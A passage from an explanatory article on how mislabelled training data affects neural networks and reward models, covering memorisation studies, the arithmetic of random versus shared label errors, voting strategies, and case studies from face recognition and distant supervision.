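Zhang and colleagues' networks matched every wrong label, whereas the Instagram networks apparently matched few. This is partly because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the data corrupted. When they corrupted the data by randomising labels, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had matched most of its training labels, then fell as it matched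 the rest.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes the same two phases. Early in training, the correct labels dominate the average adjustment, and the network gives the right answer even for many training examples with wrong labels. Later it fits the wrong labels too and loses much of this accuracy. A developer can therefore limit the damage by stopping training near peak accuracy (early stopping), but needs some clean examples to find the peak.

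The number of passes over the data determines how far a network gets into the second phase. The first time a network processes an example, it can't have memorised the label, so any correct prediction must come from general patterns. Mahajan and colleagues ordinarily trained on ImageNet for 100 passes, but their Instagram networks made only about two passes over the billions of images, so they had very little opportunity to memorise individual wrong hashtags.

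Capacity, roughly the number of parameters, also matters. Zhang and colleagues' small network had about 33 parameters for each of its 50,000 photographs. The network in the Instagram noise test had about 193 million for a billion images, or one for every five images. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can match any set of labels on n examples, where d is the number of input values in each example. For a billion images, this network would need more than two billion parameters, over ten times what the Instagram network had. A cleverer design might need fewer, but the gap is large.

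More data also makes memorisation slower. Arpit and colleagues found that networks of a fixed size took longer to fit larger training sets, and that the time rose much more steeply when some of the images were random pixels. A new example with real patterns mostly repeats what the network has already learned, but a random example has to be memorised separately, and a network of fixed size can memorise only a limited number of them.

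Mahajan and colleagues think their networks were highly robust to noise because the networks underfit the data, meaning that they were too small to match even the training labels well. Their evidence for underfitting is that larger networks gained more from extra images. However, they didn't repeat the noise test with networks of different sizes or with more passes through the data, so the link between underfitting and robustness remains an inference. If it is right, a much larger network trained for longer on the same hashtags could lose more accuracy to wrong labels than theirs did.

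Larger networks generally lost less accuracy to noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, so small networks are not always safer. Arpit and colleagues found no relationship between network size and accuracy on new images when they trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Emam and colleagues describe a pattern that may reconcile some of these results: as networks grow, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, so middle-sized networks are affected most. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2019 that this effect was strongest when they had added label noise, and that early stopping made it much weaker. Very large networks can apparently fit the wrong labels with less effect on their other answers.

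Standard techniques against overfitting also help, though they don't prevent memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels with little harm to learning from real ones. But Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network matched about 90% of its random labels even with such techniques.

A network that memorises wrong labels may still keep what it has learned about images in general. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reported that networks trained on entirely random labels still learned useful features if the training also used altered copies of each image, such as crops. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. This could help explain why pretraining on noisy hashtags works, since developers discard the final layer before fine-tuning. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization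 in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines the similar idea that the inner layers of a network trained on shuffled labels may predict true labels better than the network's output does. Neither finding helps a model that is trained on noisy labels and then used without further training on clean ones.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that perfectly memorised the same random labels agree on the training examples but still differ substantially on new inputs. Memorising random errors therefore doesn't seem to make different networks repeat the same mistakes on new inputs. If that also holds when only some labels are wrong, averaging several networks should recover some of the lost accuracy. It wouldn't remove a systematic error, which every network could learn.

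### Wrong labels from the web and from people

In nearly all these experiments, researchers generated the wrong labels at random. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, compared such synthetic errors with real ones at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%. They used Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, and Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models. To collect real errors, the Google-led team searched the web for images of each category and paid three to five workers per image to judge whether the label was correct. They then replaced clean training images with mislabelled web images, such as a picture of a fly from a search for "ladybug".

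Web errors usually did much less harm than synthetic ones. In one example from *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020), a network trained on Stanford Cars with 60% wrong labels reached 66% accuracy with web errors and 9% with synthetic ones. The table shows an ordinary network's best accuracy at any point in training, averaged over the ten noise rates.

| Training set | Synthetic errors | Web errors |
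|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained on ImageNet | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Pretraining on clean labels protected the networks from both synthetic and web label errors, and Jiang and colleagues recommend it as a simple way to deal with noisy labels. On Mini-ImageNet the benefit is partly artificial, because the pretrained network had already learned the same hundred categories from correct labels. The best accuracy also does not reflect what happened later in training. Between the noise rates, the final accuracy of the pretrained Mini-ImageNet networks varied four times as much with synthetic errors as with web errors, so most of the difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of error came from memorisation after the peak.

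Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones, as a fly somewhat resembles a ladybird. In a related result, Rolnick and colleagues had found that adding randomly labelled pictures from outside CIFAR-10's ten classes reduced accuracy only about half as much as adding mislabelled pictures from inside them.

Another possible reason makes the result less reassuring. Every Mini-ImageNet test image belonged to one of the hundred categories, so the test contained no flies except by accident, and a network that had learned to call flies ladybirds would have lost no accuracy. The workers decided by majority which labels were wrong, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as a correct label. The study's web errors are therefore mistakes that people could easily see when asked to check.

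Web errors were also harder to correct for. On Stanford Cars, networks trained with web errors lost almost no accuracy after their peak, so early stopping could help little. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors are realistic. They developed a training method that gives less weight to examples whose labels disagree with the network's predictions and blends pairs of images. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, their method improved the best accuracy by 16.3% with synthetic errors but by only 2.4% with web errors.

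They also compared a larger weak dataset with a smaller clean one. WebVision has about 2.4 million web images in the same thousand categories as ImageNet, with labels that nobody checked. A network trained on it in the standard way scored 61.7% on ImageNet's validation images, and their new method raised this to 67.5%. The same network design trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million hand-labelled photographs scored 80.3%. The images came from different sources and the training settings differed, so label errors don't account for the whole gap. Still, without later training on clean data, the network trained on WebVision scored well below the one trained on ImageNet, despite having nearly twice as many images.

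Errors by human annotators may be worse than either web or synthetic ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared their errors with synthetic errors at the same noise rate. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, and training with them was harder. The paper suggests that people tend to choose the wrong label when an image is ambiguous or misleading, so the image helps the network learn the mistake. The human errors also stayed within the test's categories, unlike a picture of a fly returned by a web search for ladybirds. Preference labels are more like these human labels than like web search results, because an annotator who chooses wrongly between two responses always picks the one that the reward model should have scored lower.

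## Why does more data cancel random errors but not shared ones?

Rolnick and colleagues attributed their networks' tolerance of random labels to averaging, because the wrong labels push the network in all directions while the few correct ones push it the same way. With simple algebra, we can calculate how many extra labels are needed to make up for random errors and identify when extra labels don't help.

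### A random flip between two answers

Suppose a label can take only two values, A or B, as in a preference pair. Let p be the probability that a correct label is A. If one response is plainly better, p is 1 or 0, and if well-informed people disagree about the pair, p lies in between. Now let every label flip to the other value with the same probability e, whatever the pair contains. An observed A can arise in two ways. Either the correct label was A and didn't flip, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the correct label was B and did flip, which has probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

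P(observed label is A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from each side gives a more useful form:

P(observed label is A) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

The noise therefore multiplies the likelier answer's lead by 1 − 2e, which shrinks the lead but doesn't reverse it as long as e is below one half. If 90% of correct labels are A and a quarter of all labels flip, 70% of the observed labels are A. If 40% flip, 58% are A. In both cases, a learner that picks the likelier answer still picks A. When e is exactly one half, the observed labels split evenly whatever the correct answer is. Above one half the factor is negative, so more labels make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

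A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. When the two answers are about equally common, the share of As in n labels typically differs from its expected value by about 1/(2√n), so halving this fluctuation takes four times as many labels. If noise multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, the fluctuation has to shrink by the same factor, which takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Dividing the size of a noisy dataset by this number gives its effective sample size, the number of clean labels that would detect the lead equally well.

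| Share of labels flipped | Share of the lead that remains | Noisy labels worth one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 |

By this rule, 100,000 labels with a 30% flip rate are worth 16,000 clean ones. If a clean label costs ten times as much as a noisy one, noisy labels are better value at a flip rate of 30% but worse at 40%.

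The rule fits close calls, where even correct labels vary. When the right answer is certain, clean labels don't fluctuate at all, and flips cost more than the table suggests. The classic analysis of that case is by Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their example is a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by their appearance, with a thorough search of each traveller providing the label. The official has a list of N possible rules, one of which is right. If the searches are never wrong, the official can discard a rule the first time a traveller contradicts it. To end up, with probability 1 − δ, with a rule that errs on at most a share ε of travellers, this many searches are enough:

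(1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

If searches are sometimes wrong, even the right rule will clash with some of them, so Angluin and Laird have the official choose the rule with the fewest clashes. The right rule clashes with the labels at rate e, because every clash is a flipped label. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers clashes with the correct labels among those travellers and with the flipped labels among the rest, a rate of d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e, or e + d(1 − 2e). Any rule that errs on more than a share ε therefore clashes more often than the right one by at least ε(1 − 2e). Their proof then asks how many searches make this gap show up reliably, and the answer is:

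2 / (ε(1 − 2e))² × ln(2N/δ)

Suppose there are 1,000 rules and the official wants to be 98% sure of a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. If every search is correct, 55 are enough. If a quarter of the searches give the wrong result, about 2,300 are enough, and at 40% about 14,400. Going from 25% to 40% wrong multiplies the number by 6.25, as in the table, but going from none to 25% multiplies it by more than 40. These are upper limits on the number needed, and Angluin and Laird mention a tighter one that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

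The official doesn't need to know the error rate, e, beforehand. The right rule disagrees with the labels at rate e and every other rule disagrees more often, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of e. This estimate is sound only if the errors are random.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Developers who know how often labels flip can build this into training. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss small, which measures how badly the model's output fits a label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced the ordinary loss with a corrected one. Write y for the observed label, −y for the opposite label, t for the model's output, and e(y) for the probability that a label flips when the truth is y. The corrected loss is:

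corrected loss(t, y) = [(1 − e(−y)) × loss(t, y) − e(y) × loss(t, −y)] / [1 − e(y) − e(−y)]

The simplest loss is 0 when the output matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. If a quarter of the labels in each class are flipped, the corrected loss is −0.5 for a match and 1.5 for a mismatch. When the model's answer is right, 75% of the noisy labels match it, so the corrected loss averages 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0. When the answer is wrong, 75% of them differ from it, so the average is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1. These averages equal the ordinary loss on clean labels.

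The correction doesn't remove the fluctuations. A match and a mismatch now differ by 2 instead of 1, so one unlucky label adds twice as much error. Natarajan and colleagues prove an upper bound on this sampling error that is proportional to 1/(1 − e(y) − e(−y)). Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting the increase multiplies the number of labels needed by the square of that factor, which for equal flip rates is the 1/(1 − 2e)² found above.

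The correction is more useful for class-dependent errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that annotators label one wolf in five a dog and never label a dog a wolf. The observed probability of "wolf" is then 0.8 times the true one, so it exceeds 50% only when the true probability exceeds 62.5%. A model trained normally will label a photograph "dog" even if it has a 60% chance of showing a wolf. More data only makes the model's estimate of this wrong cut-off more precise. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two classes differently in the loss moves the cut-off back to 50%. Here, a mistake on a photograph labelled "wolf" should count 1.5 times as much as a mistake on one labelled "dog". On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, their methods classified over 88% of the test examples correctly.

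For preference pairs, the classes are "first response" and "second response", and a habit of favouring the first response would be class-dependent error. Developers can shuffle the order in which annotators see the responses, which makes this error random with respect to quality. Both remedies rely on the error rate being the same for every example in a class.

### Ten classes instead of two

With more than two classes, the right answer only has to be the most common label, not the majority. If there are K classes and a fraction e of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, the right class has a share of 1 − e and each wrong class has e/(K − 1). The right class therefore leads as long as e is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand.

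In Rolnick and colleagues' test with 20 random labels for each clean one, the right digit gets on average 3 labels in 21, or 14.3%, and each wrong digit gets 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The right digit therefore leads each wrong digit by 4.8 percentage points, even though 86% of the labels are wrong. In 100 labels this is a lead of about five, but chance typically moves the difference by about five, so a wrong digit will often come out ahead. In 2,500 labels the right digit has about 357 and each wrong digit about 238, a lead of 119, which is nearly five times the typical fluctuation.

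With r random labels for each clean one, the lead is 1/(1 + r), and the total number of labels needed should grow roughly with (1 + r)². Going from 10 random labels per clean one to 50 should take (51/11)², or about 21 times as many labels. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, it took about 23 times as many.

A mixture with 20 random labels per clean one is harder to learn from when there are only two classes. Half of the random labels are right by luck, so 11 of every 21 labels are right and 10 are wrong. The correct class still leads by 4.8 percentage points, but every label now counts for one of the two classes being compared, so the counts fluctuate more and the learner needs roughly four times as many labels to detect the lead as it would with ten classes. In general, a given share of wrong labels does the most harm with two classes, because they all fall on the same wrong answer.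 Preference pairs have two classes, so results with ten or a thousand classes overstate how many wrong labels a reward model could tolerate.

### Error rates that depend on the example

Annotators make more mistakes on some examples than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip rate be a different number e(x) for every example x. The algebra is the same as before, one example at a time:

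P(observed label is A, given x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e(x)) × (p(x) − 1/2)

If the error rate e(x) is below one half for every example, the errors don't change which answer is more likely, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the clean ones. This is true however the error rate varies between examples, even if a learner can predict from the content which ones have more errors.

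An average error rate below one half doesn't guarantee that more data will lead a learner to the correct rule, as a small example from Angluin and Laird shows. The correct label for both of two items, a and b, is "yes". Item a makes up 10% of the data and its label is flipped 60% of the time, while item b makes up the other 90% and its label is flipped 48% of the time. The correct rule, "yes to both", disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong, but the rule "yes to b only" disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will choose the wrong one, and will do so more reliably with more data.

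Menon and colleagues also bound how far a classifier can fall short when the condition only just holds. If it does slightly worse than the best possible classifier on noisy labels, its shortfall on clean labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2m) times as large, where m is the highest flip rate of any example. If m is 45%, a shortfall of one point on noisy labels could mean ten points on clean ones, though a second bound is milder when very noisy examples are rare. With infinite data, a model would learn the right preference for a group of pairs with 49% wrong labels and the wrong one for a group with 51%. With any realistic amount of data, the results for the two groups would differ little, because at 49% it takes 2,500 noisy labels to equal one clean label.

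Uneven noise also distorts probabilities when it leaves the more likely answer unchanged. Menon and colleagues prove that 50% is the only cut-off that this kind of noise preserves. Suppose 90% of well-informed people would prefer the first response in each of two preference pairs, and the flip rate is 10% for one pair and 40% for the other. The recorded votes would then favour the first response 82% and 58% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, but the recorded votes give differences of 1.5 and 0.3. A reward model fitted to these votes would rank the responses correctly in both pairs but underestimate the difference between them. Developers train chatbots on the scores, not just the rankings, so these errors carry over into training.

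Uneven noise is fairly benign when most errors fall on examples where the answer is close. Annotators probably err this way, and Menon and colleagues think it a reasonable model of human labelling. If the flip rate is highest at a true probability of 50% and falls toward 0% and 100%, then under some further conditions the noisy probabilities keep the examples in the same order as the true ones. A learner can then rank examples correctly as well as classify them.

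All of these results assume a learner that can represent any pattern in the data. Menon and colleagues warn that the results may fail for a more limited learner, and cite an earlier proof by Long and Servedio that a common way of training linear classifiers can do no better than guessing even when the flips are random. The algebra therefore shows that the right answer can still be recovered from the labels, but whether a particular network recovers it has to be tested by experiment.

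### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose a company has two sets of preference pairs. In every pair one response is really better, and in both sets 22% of the labels are wrong.

In the random-flip set, annotators mislabel 22% of pairs regardless of content. Every pair has a 78% chance of a correct label, so a flexible learner's accuracy on new pairs approaches 100% as the set grows.

In 20% of the pairs in the length-bias set, the better response is the shorter one. Annotators choose the longer, worse response in 70% of these conflict pairs and make errors on 10% of the ordinary pairs, so the overall error rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. A flexible learner finds the more common label for each kind of pair, which is right for the ordinary pairs and wrong for the conflict pairs. Its accuracy therefore levels off at 80%, however many pairs the company collects.

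The worse model would score higher on the usual checks. The company would probably test each model on held-out pairs labelled by the same annotators. A perfect model trained on the random-flip set would agree with 78% of those labels. The length-bias model would agree with 90% of the labels on ordinary pairs and 70% on conflict pairs, or 86% overall, even though it is wrong about a fifth of the pairs. If the company estimated the noise from the best model's rate of disagreement with the labels, as Angluin and Laird suggest for random errors, it would get 14% for the length-bias set instead of the true 22%.

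The length bias does this damage only because the model can detect length. If its inputs contained no information about length, it couldn't tell conflict pairs from ordinary ones. The annotators' habit would then act as 22% random noise, and the model would still learn the correct preferences. Reward models take the whole response as input, so length is one of the easiest features for them to learn.

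We need a learning curve to see when a small clean set overtakes a large biased one. We assume that a learner trained on n clean pairs errs on a fraction 10/√n of new pairs, which is 20% with 2,500 pairs and 1% with a million. The 10 is invented, and real curves have other shapes. We also assume, as derived above, that a learner needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many noisy pairs as clean ones to reach the same accuracy. For the length-bias set, we apply both assumptions separately to ordinary and conflict pairs, with the learner moving towards whichever response most annotators chose.

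| Labelled pairs | Clean labels | Random flips (22%) | Length bias (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 80.0% | 64.3% | 70.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| 40,000 | 95.0% | 91.1% | 77.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 79.5% |

On these assumptions, 2,500 clean pairs do slightly better than a million pairs with length bias. The random-flip set needs only about three times as many pairs as the clean set to reach any given accuracy. At 2,500 pairs, the length-bias set does better than the random-flip set because four-fifths of its pairs have a much lower error rate. A small pilot study would therefore lead the company to choose the wrong dataset.

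The comparison also depends on price. Suppose a clean label costs 30 times as much as an ordinary one, so that 2,500 clean pairs cost the same as 75,000 ordinary pairs. The clean pairs would give about 80% accuracy. The ordinary pairs would give about 93% if their errors were random flips, but about 78% if they shared a length bias. With a fifth of that budget, 15,000 biased pairs would give about 76% and 500 clean pairs only about 55%. Ordinary labels are therefore the better purchase on a small budget even when they share a bias, but clean labels become better as the budget grows.

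The smaller the share of pairs that most annotators get wrong, the more pairs a clean set needs to overtake a biased set of any size. If that share is 20%, the clean set needs (10/0.2)² = 2,500 pairs. If it is 5%, the clean set needs (10/0.05)² = 40,000. So when a shared error affects only a few kinds of pair, a large biased set can stay ahead until the clean set is much larger.

### One label per item or several

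A company with a fixed labelling budget can also ask several annotators about the same pair and take the majority vote. If each annotator is right with probability 0.7 and their errors are independent, three votes give the right answer with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula for any odd number of votes.

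A majority vote of three labels is more accurate than a single label, but it uses three times as many labels. In effective sample size, a label that is right 70% of the time is worth (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 of a clean label. The majority of three such labels is right 78.4% of the time, so it is worth (2 × 0.784 − 1)² = 0.32 of a clean label, or 0.11 per vote. Three single labels on three different pairs are therefore worth about 50% more than three votes on one pair.

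Labelling each item only once requires more items, though, and items may cost money too. Sheng and colleagues give the example of photographs that somebody has to go out and take. The table's last column gives the cost of a new item, as a multiple of the cost of one label, at which the two approaches are equally good.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of three votes | Worth per label, single | Worth per label, three votes | Break-even cost of an item |
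|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.0 labels |
| 80% | 89.6% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.7 labels |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 4.1 labels |

When labels are 70% accurate, buying one label per item is better than buying several, as long as a new item costs less than about the price of a label. For preference data a new item is usually cheap, since a language model can write two more responses in seconds, while an annotator may need minutes to read them. If errors were independent, companies should nearly always collect one label per pair of responses.

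Experiments on ordinary classification tasks give more mixed results. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on 12 datasets to which they had added random errors. When a new item cost three times as much as a label and annotators were right 60% of the time, five votes per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. When new items were free, either strategy could do better. On a dataset of mushrooms, labelling new mushrooms once each did better when annotators were 80% accurate, but adding votes to the same 100 mushrooms did better when they were 60% accurate. The calculation above implies that new items should always do better when they are free, but it assumes a learner that averages perfectly over similar items. Decision trees instead fit some of the individual errors, so they gain more from having those errors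 removed.

Sheng and colleagues also found that it matters which items get the extra votes. At 60% accuracy, spreading the votes evenly gave an average of 73.7% correct on the 12 datasets. Concentrating them on items where both the existing votes and the current model were uncertain gave 79.5%.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, came closer to the calculation by improving the learner. Their method trains a model on the raw labels, then estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. It then retrains, giving more weight to reliable workers' labels. Majority voting can't estimate reliability when each item has a single label, because there is no second vote to compare. Khetan and colleagues proved that if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, one label per item is the best use of a fixed budget.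 In their experiments, it was also best at much lower accuracy.

One test simulated 100 workers labelling the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each worker had a one-in-five chance of being always right, and the rest guessed at random. Labelling as many images as possible, once each, gave the lowest error. Five labels per image worked better than one with an older method, which estimates workers' reliability from images they label in common. Single labels also worked best on ImageNet, with 1,000 simulated workers and a budget of 1.2 million labels.

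The most realistic test used crowd workers' original answers about which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each image in COCO, an object-detection dataset. For a fixed budget, labelling more images once each again worked better than labelling fewer images several times. With all nine answers per image, Khetan and colleagues' method scored 0.451 on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for a model trained on COCO's final labels. Nine independent votes from reasonably accurate workers should have left few errors. One likely reason for the gap is that workers missed the same objects, though the final labels may also differ from the workers' answers for other reasons.

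### Why votes don't remove shared errors

The voting formula assumes that annotators err independently and are right more often than not. Sheng and colleagues point out that if annotators are right less than half the time, a majority vote is worse than a single label and gets worse as voters are added. At an accuracy of 40%, a majority of three votes is right 35% of the time. Sheng and colleagues add that real labellers' errors are probably correlated, which their simulations left out.

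In the length-bias set, annotators are right on only 30% of the conflict pairs. Taking the majority of three votes raises the error rate there from 70% to 78%, and eleven votes raise it to 92%. On the ordinary pairs, three votes cut the error rate from 10% to 3%. Overall, three votes reduce the share of wrong labels from 22% to 18%, but a flexible learner trained on the majority labels would still end up at 80% accuracy, because the votes removed errors that more data would have cancelled anyway.

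Estimating each annotator's reliability could do harm. Suppose the 70% arises because seven annotators in ten always choose the longer response on conflict pairs and the other three never do, and that both groups err on 10% of ordinary pairs. A model trained on their labels learns to prefer the longer response on conflict pairs. The annotators with the length habit then agree with the model on 92% of pairs, and the careful ones on only 72%. Khetan and colleagues' method would rate the careful annotators as less reliable and reduce their weight. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a worker's chance of error on an item depends only on the item's true class.

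### Adding a few clean labels to many weak ones

A company can use both a biased set and a clean one by training on the biased set first and then on the clean one, as in pretraining on hashtags and fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) offers a theory of when this should work. A learner first uses m weakly labelled examples to learn features, the internal description of an input that a network's final layer uses. It then uses n clean examples to learn how to get from those features to the right answer.

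With n clean labels alone, the usual guarantee is that the learner's excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many clean labels. Robinson and colleagues prove that with enough weak labels added, the error can fall in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the same cut takes about ten times as many clean labels. The number of weak labels needed grows with the square of n when they are categories, and with the fourth power of n when they are continuous numbers. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 clean labels would call for about a million categorical weak labels, and 10,000 would call for about 100 million. The speed-up shrinks if there are fewer weak labels or the weak task is hard to learn. Robinson and colleagues report that their experiments on a range of tasks followed the predicted rates.

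The theorem requires that if a change to the features makes no difference to predicting the weak labels, it makes little difference to predicting the clean ones. Otherwise the network could learn the weak task perfectly and lose information the clean task needs. Robinson and colleagues also measure excess error against the best predictor that uses the features best suited to the weak task. If those features are poor for the clean task, the learner will quickly approach a poor result.

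The theory suits systematic errors better than random ones. It assumes that some set of features predicts the weak labels exactly, which is true of a labelling rule that always makes the same mistakes. Random flips break this assumption and add an error term, though Robinson and colleagues say their bounds can accommodate one. The theory therefore allows weak labels to be consistently wrong, provided that training on clean labels follows.

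The length-bias set would probably meet the condition. A model has to represent both length and quality to predict its labels well, since annotators mostly chose the better response when the two didn't conflict. A modest number of clean comparisons, especially of pairs where length and quality conflict, could then teach the final layer to stop rewarding length. But if annotators had chosen the longer response every time, a model could predict every label without learning anything about quality, so it would have to learn quality from the clean comparisons alone.

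## Where did volume fail to overcome label errors?

The two sets of preference pairs in the last section were invented, but researchers had found the same problem in real data long before companies trained chatbots on preferences. In the cases below, extra examples either did not help or helped much less than a modest amount of checking. In nearly all of them, a single procedure produced the whole dataset, so any flaw in it turned up in every batch.

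### Face recognition

Face-recognition networks learn from photographs labelled with the identity of the person shown. MS-Celeb-1M has about ten million pictures of 100,000 celebrities, found by searching the web for each celebrity's name, and its builders deliberately left the label errors in. MegaFace has 4.7 million pictures of some 670,000 people, which a program grouped by person by comparing the faces in Flickr users' albums.

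Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, sorted samples of both collections by hand into correct, doubtful and wrong identities. They estimated that typically over 30% of the labels in face datasets of more than a million images are wrong, and found that this share rose steeply with size. They then trained the same network on each full collection, on a sample of it, and on that sample after cleaning. They tested how accurately each trained network picked out the right person from a gallery of over a million other faces. The table gives accuracy with an ordinary training objective and with A-Softmax, which pushes the features of different people further apart.

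| Training set | Images | Ordinary objective | A-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, full | 8.6 million | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, sample | 3.7 million | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, sample after cleaning | 1.76 million | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| MegaFace, full | 4.7 million | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| MegaFace, sample | 2.7 million | 59.7% | 63.1% |
| MegaFace, sample after cleaning | 1.5 million | 62.9% | 68.9% |

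Cleaning removed about half of each sample and still raised accuracy by three to six points. The cleaned MS-Celeb-1M sample had a fifth as many images as the full set and came within about a point of its accuracy. The cleaned MegaFace sample, a third the size of the full set, was slightly less accurate than the full set with one objective and slightly more accurate with the other. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that noisy data takes "a few orders more samples" to match clean data, but these figures support a factor of three to five.

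Volume did make up for errors here, but inefficiently. If the rest of MS-Celeb-1M was as bad as the sample, the full set held about four million good images, more than twice as many as the cleaned sample, but the extra images added at most one point. The cleaned samples probably still had errors too, because Wang and colleagues used the fastest of three checking methods, a yes-or-no question about each face, which had been the least accurate in their own trial.

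Wang and colleagues also repeated the dilution test of Rolnick and colleagues, whose networks had learned well with many random labels for each clean one. They took between 100,000 and a million clean faces and added up to five times as many randomly mislabelled ones. Accuracy fell well short of the clean baseline. They suggest that noise does more harm with 10,000 classes than with ten. That seems to conflict with the algebra of the last section, where evenly spread errors were easier to outvote when there were more classes. A likelier reason is that each class has few examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, while Wang and colleagues' clean collection has about 29 per person and MegaFace about seven, so the face datasets have very little to average over.

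Some of the errors were also systematic. MegaFace's grouping program sometimes put several people in one group, so every picture of the second person carried the same wrong name. Two conditions were therefore missing: enough examples of each class and random errors.

Researchers responded by changing how they trained models and by automating the cleaning. In 2020, Sub-center ArcFace allowed each identity several clusters of faces, so that mislabelled pictures could be grouped in a separate cluster. In 2021, WebFace260M used successive recognition models to reduce 260 million web faces to a cleaner set of 42 million.

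The latest audit suggests that further cleaning now helps little. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined MS1MV3, a cleaned descendant of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.2 million images, and still found nearly 1,900 people split across two or more labels. Giving each of them a single label raised average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.23%. Removing near-identical pictures, 15% of the set, raised it to 97.27%, while removing the same number at random gave 97.18%. With two training runs per version, these differences are barely detectable. The clearer benefit was speed, as the network trained without near-duplicates matched the original's best accuracy in about 24% fewer training steps.

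### Sentences labelled by a database

Relation extraction means finding facts in text, such as who founded a company or where somebody was born. In the 2000s, the standard hand-labelled collection for this task had about 17,000 examples. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, replaced the annotators with Freebase, a large public database of facts. If Freebase linked two names by some relation, they treated any sentence containing both names as an example of that relation, a method called distant supervision. For example, Freebase lists Richmond as a place in Virginia, so "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" becomes a training example for "contains".

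The rule let Mintz and colleagues train on 1.8 million facts covering 102 relations, with 800,000 Wikipedia articles as text. Their classifier extracted 10,000 facts that were not in Freebase, and about 68% of them were correct. A set of 17,000 examples covering two dozen relations would not have been enough for this, though they did not test a system trained on hand-labelled data on the same task.

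"Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data" (Mintz et al., 2009) labelled a sentence as an example of a relation if it mentioned two entities that the Freebase database listed as having that relation. Mintz et al. knew that this would mislabel some sentences. "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" becomes an example of "contains", although it doesn't say where Nantes is. They expected the classifier to cope by combining evidence from many sentences about the same pair. This worked better for "contains", where 84% of the top 100 extractions were right, than for a film's director, where only 44% were. A sentence such as "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan" would fit a writer or producer just as well.

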